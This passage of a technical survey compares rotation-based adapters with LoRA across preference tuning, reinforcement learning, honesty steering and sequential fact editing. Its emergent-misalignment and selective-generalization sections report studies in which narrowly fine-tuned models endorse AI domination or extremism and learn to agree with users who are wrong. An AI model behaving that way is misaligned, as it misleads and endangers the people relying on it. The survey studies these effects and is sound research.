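| Full RoPO | 17.9 | Yes |
| All four stages rotate in the same direction | 16.0 | Yes |
| Rotation on the other side of W | 15.4 | No |
| No length vector m | 12.5 | Yes |
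| No reversed stages | 11.1 | Yes |

(The full version scores slightly less here than in the main results because the team lists 11.00 instead of 11.38 for one benchmark.)

Without the learned lengths m, RoPO is a pure rotation, and its mean of 12.5 is no better than the 13.2 of rank-16 LoRA. Full RoPO's lead over LoRA therefore can't come from rotation alone. It may come from the lengths or from combining them with rotation, but the team did not train a version with lengths and no rotation. DoRA also learns lengths separately, and at rank 4 it beat LoRA by 2.2 points. RoPO beat DoRA by 3.4 points, which could be a benefit of rotation or a result of the untuned learning rates. Scaling each neuron made almost no difference to HOFT, the two-sided reflection method discussed earlier. RoPO may rely more on scaling because its rotations are much more restricted.

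These results also count against energy as the explanation. The version without m keeps the energy exactly constant, yet it scored lower than the version that rotates on the other side and changes the energy. The 2.5-point gap between full RoPO and that other-side version, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that constant energy helps, may be mostly noise.

The version with all four stages turning the same way gives a rough idea of the noise. Reversing a rotation by an angle θ gives a rotation by −θ. The angles all start at zero and can take either sign, and Adam, the optimizer the team used, treats both signs alike. So this version is the same method as full RoPO, unless the team changed something else, but the two still differ by 1.9 points on average. Each mean rests on one training run per model, so a gap of 2.5 points is weak evidence. The drop of more than five points without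 m is harder to attribute to noise.

All these scores measure how well the model learned its new preferences. The team didn't test how much each version forgot, which constant energy should affect most.

### What the models retained

To test forgetting, the team first trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then on conversations, and finally on preferences. They measured its average accuracy on the commonsense questions before and after the later stages:

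| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before the later stages | 85.04 |
| RoPO | 85.43 |
| IPO | 85.09 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 84.97 |
| Full DPO | 83.84 |
| KTO | 76.22 |
| R-DPO | 70.35 |

IPO, KTO and R-DPO are variants of DPO with different losses, and here they retrain all the weights. LoRA lost less than 0.1 points of the old accuracy, so there was almost no loss for rotation to prevent. IPO also kept the old accuracy, without an adapter. RoPO still combines learning and retention better, because LoRA and IPO both gained less on the preference benchmarks, though LoRA's gain might change with tuning.

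The largest drops in score may not reflect lost knowledge. R-DPO scored 25% on a set of yes-or-no questions, well below chance. The researchers read some of the failed answers and found that models had given the content of an option instead of naming it, or had replied that they didn't know. Part of the test therefore measures whether a model still follows the answer format.

The 2025 paper includes a test that the team calls out-of-distribution. They trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, and tested it on commonsense questions. RoPO scored 77.3% on GSM8K and 58.7% on the science questions in ARC, compared with 76.8% and 58.2% for LoRA and 77.3% and 57.2% for full DPO. These gaps are small, and the test again measures retention, not whether preferences learned on one kind of prompt carry over to another.

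The main benchmarks don't test this either. Their questions are new, but most are ordinary requests for help, much like the training prompts. Neither paper tests a specific behavior such as honesty or refusal, or whether the learned preferences hold up under adversarial prompts, in other languages or in long tasks with tools.

### Adapters in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become a standard way to train reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them against the known solution, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare more than twelve adapters on mathematics, but included no rotations. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, DoRA averaged 46.6%, full fine-tuning 44.9% and LoRA 42.5%. They concluded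 that people should stop using LoRA for this purpose, but on a model with 7 billion parameters, DoRA led LoRA by only 55.0% to 54.8%.

All methods used the same learning rate, which makes the ranking hard to trust. PiSSA, which starts from the principal subspace, collapsed to 0.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the principal subspace and the way reinforcement learning changes weights. But the learning rate may have been too high for PiSSA, since Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA needs a much lower one than LoRA in supervised training.

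Results also vary widely with the random seed. In one run reported in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached 84.0% on hard mathematics problems with DoRA and 77.3% with full fine-tuning. Over three seeds, DoRA averaged 74.4% and full fine-tuning 73.2%, with standard deviations of 10.9 and 7.6 points.

### Reinforcement learning as a small rotation

Researchers have also studied whether reinforcement learning already acts like a rotation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after training and finds that reinforcement learning barely rotates the principal subspaces and hardly changes the singular values. Supervised fine-tuning changes both much more, even when the two methods start from the same model and reach the same mathematics performance.

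Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, measured how closely a two-sided rotation could reproduce a model's weights after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The remaining difference was only 3% of the total weight change. This may not be strong evidence for rotation, because the singular values make up so small a part of a matrix's degrees of freedom that almost any small change to the matrix barely changes them. The researchers calculated that a small random change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moves the singular values by about 1.6% of the size of that change.

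In that model, reinforcement learning changed the singular values about as much as a random change would, with a squared size 1.02 to 1.35 times as large on average, depending on the type of matrix. The supervised fine-tuning before it changed them far more than a random change would, with a squared size 89 to 1,364 times as large. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to preserve the singular values any more than a random change would.

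In a vision-language model trained with two stages of reinforcement learning, a one-sided rotation fits the weight changes poorly. Keeping the output subspace fixed left at least 45% of the typical matrix's change unexplained, and keeping the input subspace fixed left at least 42%. Letting both subspaces change while keeping the singular values fixed left 1.8%. OFT and RoPO rotate only the input side, so they could not reproduce these weight changes, though they might learn the same skill in another way.

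Zhu and colleagues then used a two-sided rotation for the training itself. Their optimizer keeps Σ fixed and trains U and V, restoring both to exact orthogonality after every step. This is not a cheap adapter, since it trains more numbers than W contains. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Optimizer | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, best learning rate tried | 28.2 | 44.8 |
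| Muon, best learning rate tried | 29.0 | 45.5 |
| Fixed singular values, trained with AdamW | 29.4 | 47.0 |

Muon is a newer optimizer that makes each weight update close to orthogonal. The rotation version needed only one learning rate to beat the tuned baselines, and on the larger model it reached AdamW's final accuracy after 260 updates instead of 400.

The gain seems to come from how AdamW behaves when it adjusts U and V instead of W, much as DoRA's advantage seemed to come from easier training. Preserving the singular values probably doesn't explain it. When the team also trained Σ on the smaller model, accuracy was 29.6%, about the same as with Σ fixed. Pion, another optimizer that preserves the singular values through rotations, did worse than the best AdamW run on both models, although the team didn't tune it on the larger one.

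*GCPO* (2026) proposes an additive low-rank update for reinforcement learning that stays entirely outside the principal subspaces on both sides, so it leaves the strongest directions alone instead of rotating them. *GRRR* (2026) finds that when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, it rotates the weights in directions almost perpendicular to those of the fine-tuning. When each method is applied separately to the same base model, their rotations are considerably more alike. The directions that reinforcement learning uses therefore depend on the model's earlier training, which makes it risky to choose them from the pretrained weights alone.

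## Behavior changes tested outside their training data

The preference-tuning experiments tested rotation mostly on requests like those in the training data. Edits to a trait such as honesty need broader tests because they are usually meant to change the model's behavior in situations outside that data. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained a rotation-based adapter on short prompts about honesty and tested it on moral dilemmas. Clark also tried LoRA in place of the rotation-based adapter.

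The training data are 800 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share the same text, such as a question about the capital of France, but one tells the model that it is honest and the other that it is dishonest. Each prompt stops before the model answers, and nobody labels answers as better or worse. The test uses 1,360 yes-or-no dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a benchmark that other researchers built. In one, the model must decide whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project, where honesty favors yes and avoiding conflict favors no. The test prompts don't tell the model to be honest or dishonest, so any change in its answers comes from the adapter.

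### A rotation that runs in reverse

AntiPaSTO replaces W with

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + the rest of W

S contains up to 128 of W's singular values, and U and V contain the matching output and input directions. Training determines the rotation R and the changes ΔS to the singular values. The user then sets α to +1 or −1 to steer the model one way or the other, or to 0 to restore the original weights.

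Because R sits next to Vᵀ, it is an input-side rotation within the chosen directions, as in PSOFT. The ΔS term stretches those directions, so the whole adapter is not a pure rotation. Clark scores each direction by multiplying its singular value by how much the layer's inputs vary along it on the training prompts. The adapter uses the directions with the highest scores rather than simply those with the largest singular values.

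As in OFT, the rotation is a Cayley transform, here with α multiplying Q:

R(α) = (I + αQ)(I − αQ)⁻¹

Changing the sign of α gives

R(−α) = (I − αQ)(I + αQ)⁻¹ = R(α)⁻¹

so the setting −1 undoes the rotation that +1 performs. In two dimensions with q = 0.1, one setting rotates by 11.4 degrees and the other by the same angle in the opposite direction.

Flipping the sign of α nearly reverses the change to the weights when the rotation angles are small. At 11.4 degrees, the off-diagonal entries of R − I are ±0.198 and switch sign with α, while the diagonal entries are −0.02 for either sign. At 60 degrees, which Clark gives as the default limit, the off-diagonal entries are ±0.87 and the diagonal entries are −0.5, so much of the change is the same for either sign. In LoRA with an adjustable strength, W + αBA, flipping the sign of α exactly reverses the change. Reversibility therefore can't explain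 why a rotation would steer better than LoRA.

### What the training rewards

Opposite changes to the weights need not cause opposite changes in behavior, so the training loss has to encourage them. Let d be the difference between the model's internal states at the end of the honest prompt and at the end of the dishonest one, with the adapter off. Setting α to +1 changes this difference by δ₊, and setting it to −1 changes it by δ₋. The core of the loss is the product

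cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

Training pushes the product of the two cosines to be as negative as possible. Cosines of 0.8 and −0.7 give −0.56, which means one setting increases the difference between honest and dishonest while the other reduces it. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.64, which the loss penalizes. Another factor discounts changes outside an eight-dimensional subspace that Clark computes from the prompts and the weights.

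Two constraints apply to the model's output. The first limits how much probability the adapter can move between possible next words, to about 9% where the model is certain of the next word and 43% where it is quite unsure (an entropy of 2 nats). The second, which Clark switches on only halfway through training, requires the model's preferences to shift in opposite directions at +1 and −1. Training is sensitive to this delay, and the final score fell from about 15 to below 1 without it.

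Nothing in the loss determines which sign of α means honest. Clark finds out after training with a small validation set.

### A higher score with many side effects

Clark scores the results with a new measure called Steering F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both are based on a net number of flips, which is the number of honesty-related answers that steering flips in the intended direction minus the number it flips the wrong way, with a minimum of zero. Recall is this net number as a share of all the honesty questions. Precision is the net number divided by the sum of the net number and the number of flips on 40 control questions, which ask about arithmetic or arbitrary preferences such as red or blue. Clark also gives more weight to flips of answers that the model was confident about.

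The main results are for Gemma-3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped (%) | Flipped the wrong way (%) | Control answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| Plain prompt | 4.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The plain prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the engineered prompt. The steering vector is a fixed direction that a standard technique adds to the model's internal state. AntiPaSTO's score is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.3, so its lead over both prompts is much larger than the variation between seeds.

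The adapter, however, flipped 47.0% of the control answers, a larger share than it flipped among the honesty answers. An edit to honesty should not change a model's favorite color, and especially not its arithmetic. The plain prompt flipped only 13.4% of the control answers, even though some of the questions are probably close to 50/50 for the model and so easy to flip.

Much of AntiPaSTO's lead over plain prompting also depends on the confidence weighting. Applying the formula to the raw flip rates gives about 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for the plain prompt, which reduces the lead from seven times to a little over twice. On these raw rates, the adapter causes about three times as many flips as the prompt but is no more precise (37% compared with 39%). Clark gives no flip rates for the engineered prompt, so the same check isn't possible there.

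Side effects were smaller on the 270-million-parameter Gemma-3, where the adapter flipped 42.9% of honesty answers and 19.9% of control answers. On the three other models with up to 4 billion parameters, it again flipped a larger share of the controls. It beat plain prompting on all five small models, though it scored only 5.5 on Gemma-3-4B and 9.3 on Qwen3-4B.

For larger models, Clark reports the best of several exploratory runs, and most random starts failed. The best run scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 17.2 for plain prompting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best run scored 9.4, lower than the 19.9 for prompting.

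Clark also trained Gemma-3-1B on five other traits. AntiPaSTO had the highest average on four of them, but often by less than its standard deviation across seeds, so only the honesty result is clear. For friendliness, it scored 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1, and the better of the two prompts scored 6.9.

### Rotation against LoRA

Clark removed or replaced one part of the method at a time on Gemma-3-1B:

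| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| LoRA instead of the rotation adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| No rotation, only scaling | 0.2 |
| No scaling, only rotation | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| Random directions instead of selected ones | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| No limit on changes to the output | 5.2 ± 3.8 |

The version without rotation was run twice and the others three times. The full method scored 21.4 in this comparison and 31.2 in the main results, on the same model. Clark doesn't explain the difference, which is almost as large as the apparent effect of removing the scaling.

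Replacing the adapter with LoRA removed the selected directions as well as the rotation, so the gap between 21.4 and 1.0 can't be attributed to rotation alone. The gap is far too large to be explained by random seeds, and at face value it is the strongest evidence in the literature that rotation helps a behavior carry over. However, rotating random directions scored 1.8, about as low as LoRA, so rotation helped little without the selected directions.

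A better control would put an additive update in the same place:

W′(α) = U(S + αM)Vᵀ + the rest of W

where M is a small matrix with no orthogonality constraint. If this version also scored about 20, the credit would belong to the choice of directions. Clark did not run it.

It is also unclear how well Clark tuned LoRA. The paper describes the tuning as extensive and lists ranks of 8, 32 and 96, several choices of layers, and learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001. Two learning rates are few, given how sharply LoRA's results can depend on that setting. DoRA, DeLoRA and three other adapters failed too. Clark also developed the loss, the delayed constraint and the rest of the recipe around the rotation adapter, over more than 2,400 runs on small models.

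AntiPaSTO's formula changes the weights, as LoRA does. Clark's suggestion that LoRA fails because it works in the space of weights instead of activations therefore can't explain the difference between them. The evidence on scaling alone is inconsistent. It scored 0.2 in the ablation, but in the list of failed ideas, Clark credits it with some improvement.

Clark did not test any method on prompts like those in training, which is the most important gap for judging generalization. A score of 1.0 on moral dilemmas could mean that LoRA learned the honesty edit but failed to apply it to the dilemmas, or that it never learned the edit. Clark's remark that the LoRA variants either failed to learn or exploited the loss points to the second explanation. If so, the ablation shows that rotation is easier to train with this loss, but not whether behavior learned by rotation generalizes better.

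### Adapters as hypotheses about models

Clark treats each type of adapter as a hypothesis about how models represent things. For LoRA, the hypothesis is that useful changes have low rank; for OFT, that rotations preserve meaning; for DeLoRA, that direction and size should be separate; and for AntiPaSTO, that a model's own singular vectors are the natural coordinates for changing it. Clark argues that if one adapter generalizes to unfamiliar inputs and another doesn't, we can infer which structure the behavior depends on.

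Adapter experiments are appealing because they change the model and observe the effect, whereas much interpretability research only observes. But an adapter can succeed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis behind it, such as being easier to train, which is probably why DoRA succeeded. Combining results from many papers doesn't solve this, because most of those papers chose their own baselines and settings.

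Testing the hypothesis about singular vectors also requires comparing them with other coordinates. Random directions are a weak baseline, and LOFT's results on mathematics suggest that the best directions depend on the task at least as much as on the pretrained weights.

### When a narrow change spreads too far

AntiPaSTO tries to make a change spread from simple prompts to difficult decisions, but harmful changes can spread too. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) traces the finding to Betley and colleagues, who trained models on coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of open-ended questions that had nothing to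 do with code. Such models may endorse extremist politics or domination by AI.

In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times each. A second language model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA at four ranks:

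| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions (%) | Insecure code (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 93 |

The smallest adapter had the widest side effects. Each row is a single training run, but the team also compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning over several seeds. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3%.

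They explain this as a shortcut. The model's internal states already contain a direction that corresponds to a misaligned persona, and strengthening it makes insecure code a little more likely. An adapter with few degrees of freedom uses this shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding separately. As evidence, they report that LoRA moved the model's internal states toward the persona, though less at higher ranks, and that full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

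Moving toward the persona also lowered the training loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. But it lowered the loss on secure code too, with a slope of −0.37, so most of the effect was unrelated to harmful content. The insecure-code rates in the table are also low and erratic, so it is hard to tell how much each adapter had learned.

Full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. The pattern also depends on the model. With insecure code, LoRA produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, while other researchers have misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

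### How robust the effect is

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Both produced broad misalignment. Training then alternated between harmful and safe advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and in the rank-1 runs it stayed aligned through a second round of harmful training.

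The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to a similar length, they could realign the model and then misalign it again. The rapid, lasting recovery was therefore mostly an artifact of answer length. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle, but their results cast more doubt on the recovery than on the original effect, which they reproduced at both ranks. They also saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so a model can start volunteering bad advice without becoming much more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

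In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on harmful examples from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to tutor medical students badly is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries. Safe examples from almost any topic and task removed most of the misalignment. Given what Rao and colleagues found, answer lengths in this study would be worth checking too.

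*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA runs with lower training loss usually had more broad misalignment. The team tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B to find a solution that fit the harmful financial advice equally well without causing broad misalignment, and found none. As with forgetting, an adapter that learns less can look safer than it is, so a comparison between rotation and LoRA would need to match their training losses.

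### The missing experiment with rotation

No published experiment appears to have repeated this training with OFT, HRA or another orthogonal adapter, so it is unknown whether rotation spreads misalignment more or less than LoRA does. Theory is not enough to predict the answer.

If Drake and Eberstadt are right that tight limits on the update encourage the shortcut, some rotation-based methods may encourage it more than others. Block-diagonal OFT makes full-rank changes, so it might behave more like full fine-tuning, while HRA with one or two reflections might behave more like a small LoRA.

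Preserving the angles between neurons gives no obvious protection, because an input-side rotation can still redirect ordinary inputs to outputs the layer could already produce. Drake and Eberstadt could detect the persona direction before instruction tuning, so a rotation would only have to make the model use that direction more often, which rotations are well suited to do.

Drake and Eberstadt's "persona-orthogonal fine-tuning" projects the persona direction out of the model's internal states during training and restores normal operation afterwards. Despite its name, it does not use rotation. In rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code, it reduced misalignment among coherent prose answers to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when removing a random direction instead.

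*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger result from removing a whole subspace, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. However, when Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona, misalignment rose from 24% to 50% over three seeds. They think the training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona.

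### Seven ways to limit the spread

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop a narrow behavior change from generalizing more broadly. None was a rotation, though two were orthogonal in the other senses used in this literature.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The artificial goal was a model that gave bad advice about medicine and behaved well everywhere else. Each method could also use about 300 examples of good behavior. The second experiment trained a model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The extra examples in this experiment showed an assistant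 correcting mistakes about capital cities.

| Method | How it uses the examples of good behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Adds them to the training data, sometimes with extra weight | Without extra weight, no help on medical advice; with it, less spread but weaker learning |
| KL penalty | Penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities on them | Among the two best on medical advice; promising on sycophancy |
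| Representation constraint | Penalizes changes to the model's internal states on them | Promising on sycophancy |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each training step that lies along their gradient | Best on sycophancy |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of good and bad answers alongside the task | Among the two best on medical advice |
| Safe LoRA | Doesn't use them; projects the update onto the weight change from earlier alignment training | Poor in both |
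| O-LoRA | Learns them and the task in perpendicular low-rank subspaces | Poor |

No method removed the trade-off between learning the task and limiting the spread. The sycophancy results varied a lot between the six seeds, so the ranking there is uncertain.

The KL penalty is a simple method that limits changes to the model's outputs where its behavior should stay the same, without using the geometry of the weights. The two methods that restricted the form of the weight change, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, did badly. This is only indirect evidence about rotation, which restricts the weights differently. But AntiPaSTO also limits changes to the model's output probabilities, and its score fell from 21.4 to 5.2 without that limit. This kind of limit can be used with any adapter, so a comparison of rotation with LoRA should apply it to both.

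The examples of good behavior must also resemble the situations in which that behavior is meant to hold. Azarbal and colleagues report that only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. Such examples are hard to choose because people often don't know in advance where a behavior will spread.

### When wide generalization helps

The same tendency to generalize can help some edits and harm others. A model trained to admit ignorance about trivia should also admit it on other topics. But someone who trains a model to write insecure code, perhaps to create examples for a security course, doesn't want its behavior to change elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues give the example of a model that manages workers, where some assertiveness about power might be useful in that role but dangerous outside it.

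Training examples often fit both a narrow change in behavior and a broad one. Insecure code fits both the rule "write insecure code when asked for code" and the broader rule "be harmful", and the second may be easier to learn. One remedy is to add context, as Drake and Eberstadt did by presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. With the same rank-32 LoRA setup, misaligned answers on unrelated questions fell from 4.75% to zero. The model also learned less of the narrow behavior, with the share of insecure code falling from 28% to 10%.

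A desirable edit can also change behavior it shouldn't, so tests need to include questions whose answers should stay the same. Clark's 40 control questions are a small set of these, and without them AntiPaSTO's score would have looked much better than it should have.

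## Editing thousands of facts in sequence

Fact editing is narrower than honesty training, which changes how a model answers many kinds of questions. It changes one stored fact, such as who the president of the United States is, and should leave everything else alone. A model in long use may need thousands of these edits. After enough of them, many models collapse. They lose both old and new facts and may produce only gibberish. Most editing methods add each correction to the weights, so fact editing is a good test of whether rotating the weights does less damage. MOSE uses rotations instead of additions, while SPHERE still adds each correction but weakens part of it.

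### Facts as keys and values

A feed-forward layer in a transformer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Editing methods treat the second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The computation before W turns the subject of a sentence, such as "United States", into a key vector k. W then turns k into a value vector v = Wk, which carries information about the subject. To change a fact, the method uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that it maps k to v*.

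MEMIT, a widely used additive method from 2023, chooses the new matrix W′ that minimizes

‖W′k − v*‖² + λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖²

The columns of K₀ are keys collected from ordinary text. The first term is the error on the new fact, and the second is the disturbance to everything else. The solution is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ(kkᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The correction is a column vector times a row vector, so it is in effect a rank-1 LoRA update computed from a formula instead of learned through training. To edit several facts at once, one replaces k and v* with matrices that have one column per fact.

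AlphaEdit (2025) is the strongest additive baseline in most of these experiments. It confines each correction to input directions that ordinary keys don't use, called the null space of K₀, so that old outputs should stay exactly the same. However, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that ordinary keys usually use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit has to treat the least-used directions as unused, so each edit slightly disturbs old knowledge, and the disturbances add up.

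### Scoring an edit

Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model's top answer is the new one. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts. Specificity measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Researchers usually test all the edits together after making the last one, so the first edit must still work after thousands of later ones. Paraphrases are a much easier test of generalization than Clark's moral dilemmas, because they only reword a question about the same fact.

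The MOSE and SPHERE papers appear to measure specificity differently. The MOSE paper compares the model's answers before and after editing, so an unedited model would score 100%. In the SPHERE paper, an unedited Llama-3 8B scores 38.0% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and 18.1% on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements to insert, so these scores must measure agreement with some reference answer.

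### MOSE and the Procrustes problem

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, minimize the same two errors as MEMIT but require W′ = RW, an output-side rotation. To find R, they place the layer's current outputs side by side in a matrix A and the desired outputs in a matrix B:

A = [√λ WK₀, Wk] and B = [√λ WK₀, v*]

They then need the rotation that brings A as close as possible to B. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. Since a rotation doesn't change the size of A,

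‖RA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RABᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible. Let BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ (not of W). Then

tr(RABᵀ) = tr(RVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀRVΣ)

The matrix UᵀRV is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, each multiplied by a singular value, and is largest when they all equal 1. That happens when UᵀRV = I, which gives

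R = UVᵀ

This step therefore needs no learning rate, although finding v* still does.

For example, suppose a layer outputs (2, 0) for an old fact and (0, 1) for the fact to be edited, whose target is (−0.6, 0.8), 36.9 degrees away. With λ = 1, BAᵀ has rows (4, −0.6) and (0, 0.8), and the best R is a rotation by 7.1 degrees. It moves the edited fact's output about a fifth of the way to its target and also turns the old fact's output by 7.1 degrees. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the compromise can be much better because R can turn some directions more than others.

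Xu and colleagues chose rotation because it preserves two quantities that grow sharply under ROME and MEMIT, two early additive methods. The first is the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of W. The second is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, which measures how unevenly W amplifies different inputs. Both depend only on the singular values, so they are the same for RW as for W. A product of rotations is also a rotation, so they stay the same after any number of edits. The total change to W cannot exceed twice its Frobenius norm, whereas additive changes have no such limit. But as with DoRA, this limit is far too loose to protect what the model knows.

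The MOSE paper illustrates the idea by multiplying W by a long series of random rotations, and finds that neither its norm nor its condition number grows. But random rotations would ruin the model, so keeping these two quantities constant is not enough to protect it. MOSE's protection must come largely from the second term in its objective, which it shares with MEMIT. MOSE also doesn't keep the angles between neurons constant, since it rotates the output side of W.

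### What an output-side rotation can't reach

A rotation R preserves length, so RWk always has the same length as Wk. If Wk is (3, 4), with length 5, and the target is (0, 10), the closest a rotation can get is (0, 5). An additive update can produce (0, 10) exactly.

The rotation R also preserves the angle between any two outputs, so it can't give very different values to two subjects whose values are nearly identical. Keys that W maps to the same output still share an output after R is applied. In Llama-3 8B, W has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so keys can differ along at least 10,240 directions without changing the output, with or without R. An additive update can use all of those directions.

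An edit can still succeed without reaching v*, because the new answer only has to become the most likely one. MOSE's high scores suggest that vector length is rarely a serious obstacle.

### MOSE after 4,000 edits

Xu and colleagues compared MOSE with six additive methods on three models, editing 4,000 facts one at a time. These are the CounterFact results, in percent. (They call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality".)

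| Method | Llama-3 8B: efficacy | Llama-3 8B: generalization | Llama-3 8B: specificity | Qwen2.5 7B: efficacy | Llama-2 13B: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 56.9 | 32.9 | 25.2 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
| EMMET | 64.0 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 | 81.2 | 84.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 95.2 | 84.5 |
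| MOSE | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 99.8 | 92.5 |

The tests also covered ZsRE and two sets of edits to the definitions of concepts. Averaged over the three models, MOSE had higher efficacy than AlphaEdit on ZsRE (98.1% against 94.9%), on one concept set (95.4% against 82.1%) and on the other (77.7% against 69.9%). It beat AlphaEdit on all 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, by an average of 9.6 points.

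The paper's headline figure is a 12.08% improvement in editing performance. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, but it equals the relative gain in efficacy for Llama-3 on the second concept set, from 70.1% to 78.6%. They also report that MOSE kept 95.73% of the models' general abilities, which they tested by having the models judge whether one sentence implies another, answer open questions, summarize dialogues and classify sentiment. They plot the scores on each task as the edits accumulate but don't list the final scores.

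MOSE's lead was sometimes smaller when it edited many facts at once. After 100 batches of 100 ZsRE facts on Llama-2 13B, its efficacy was 87.5% and AlphaEdit's was 87.4%, although MOSE still led on specificity by 83.0% to 74.7%.

MOSE differs from the other methods in how it chooses layers as well as in its use of rotation. For each fact, it picks a layer to edit, favoring layers that respond strongly to the prompt and need little change, and then edits the two neighboring layers. In the team's ablation, a version that always edited one fixed layer performed worst. The team did not test AlphaEdit or MEMIT with the same layer selection, so it is unknown how much of MOSE's lead comes from rotation.

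MEMIT's zeros are also weak evidence about additive updates in general. The *BetaEdit* experiments used a version of MEMIT that also protects the keys of earlier edits, and it still had 87.1% efficacy on CounterFact after 5,000 single edits to Llama-3 8B. The version in the MOSE comparison probably collapsed because it lacked this protection.

### Energy and collapse

In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) blame a different quantity, hyperspherical energy, which rises when neurons bunch together. They made 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100 with each of six methods: plain fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit. After each batch, they measured the energy and the three editing scores.

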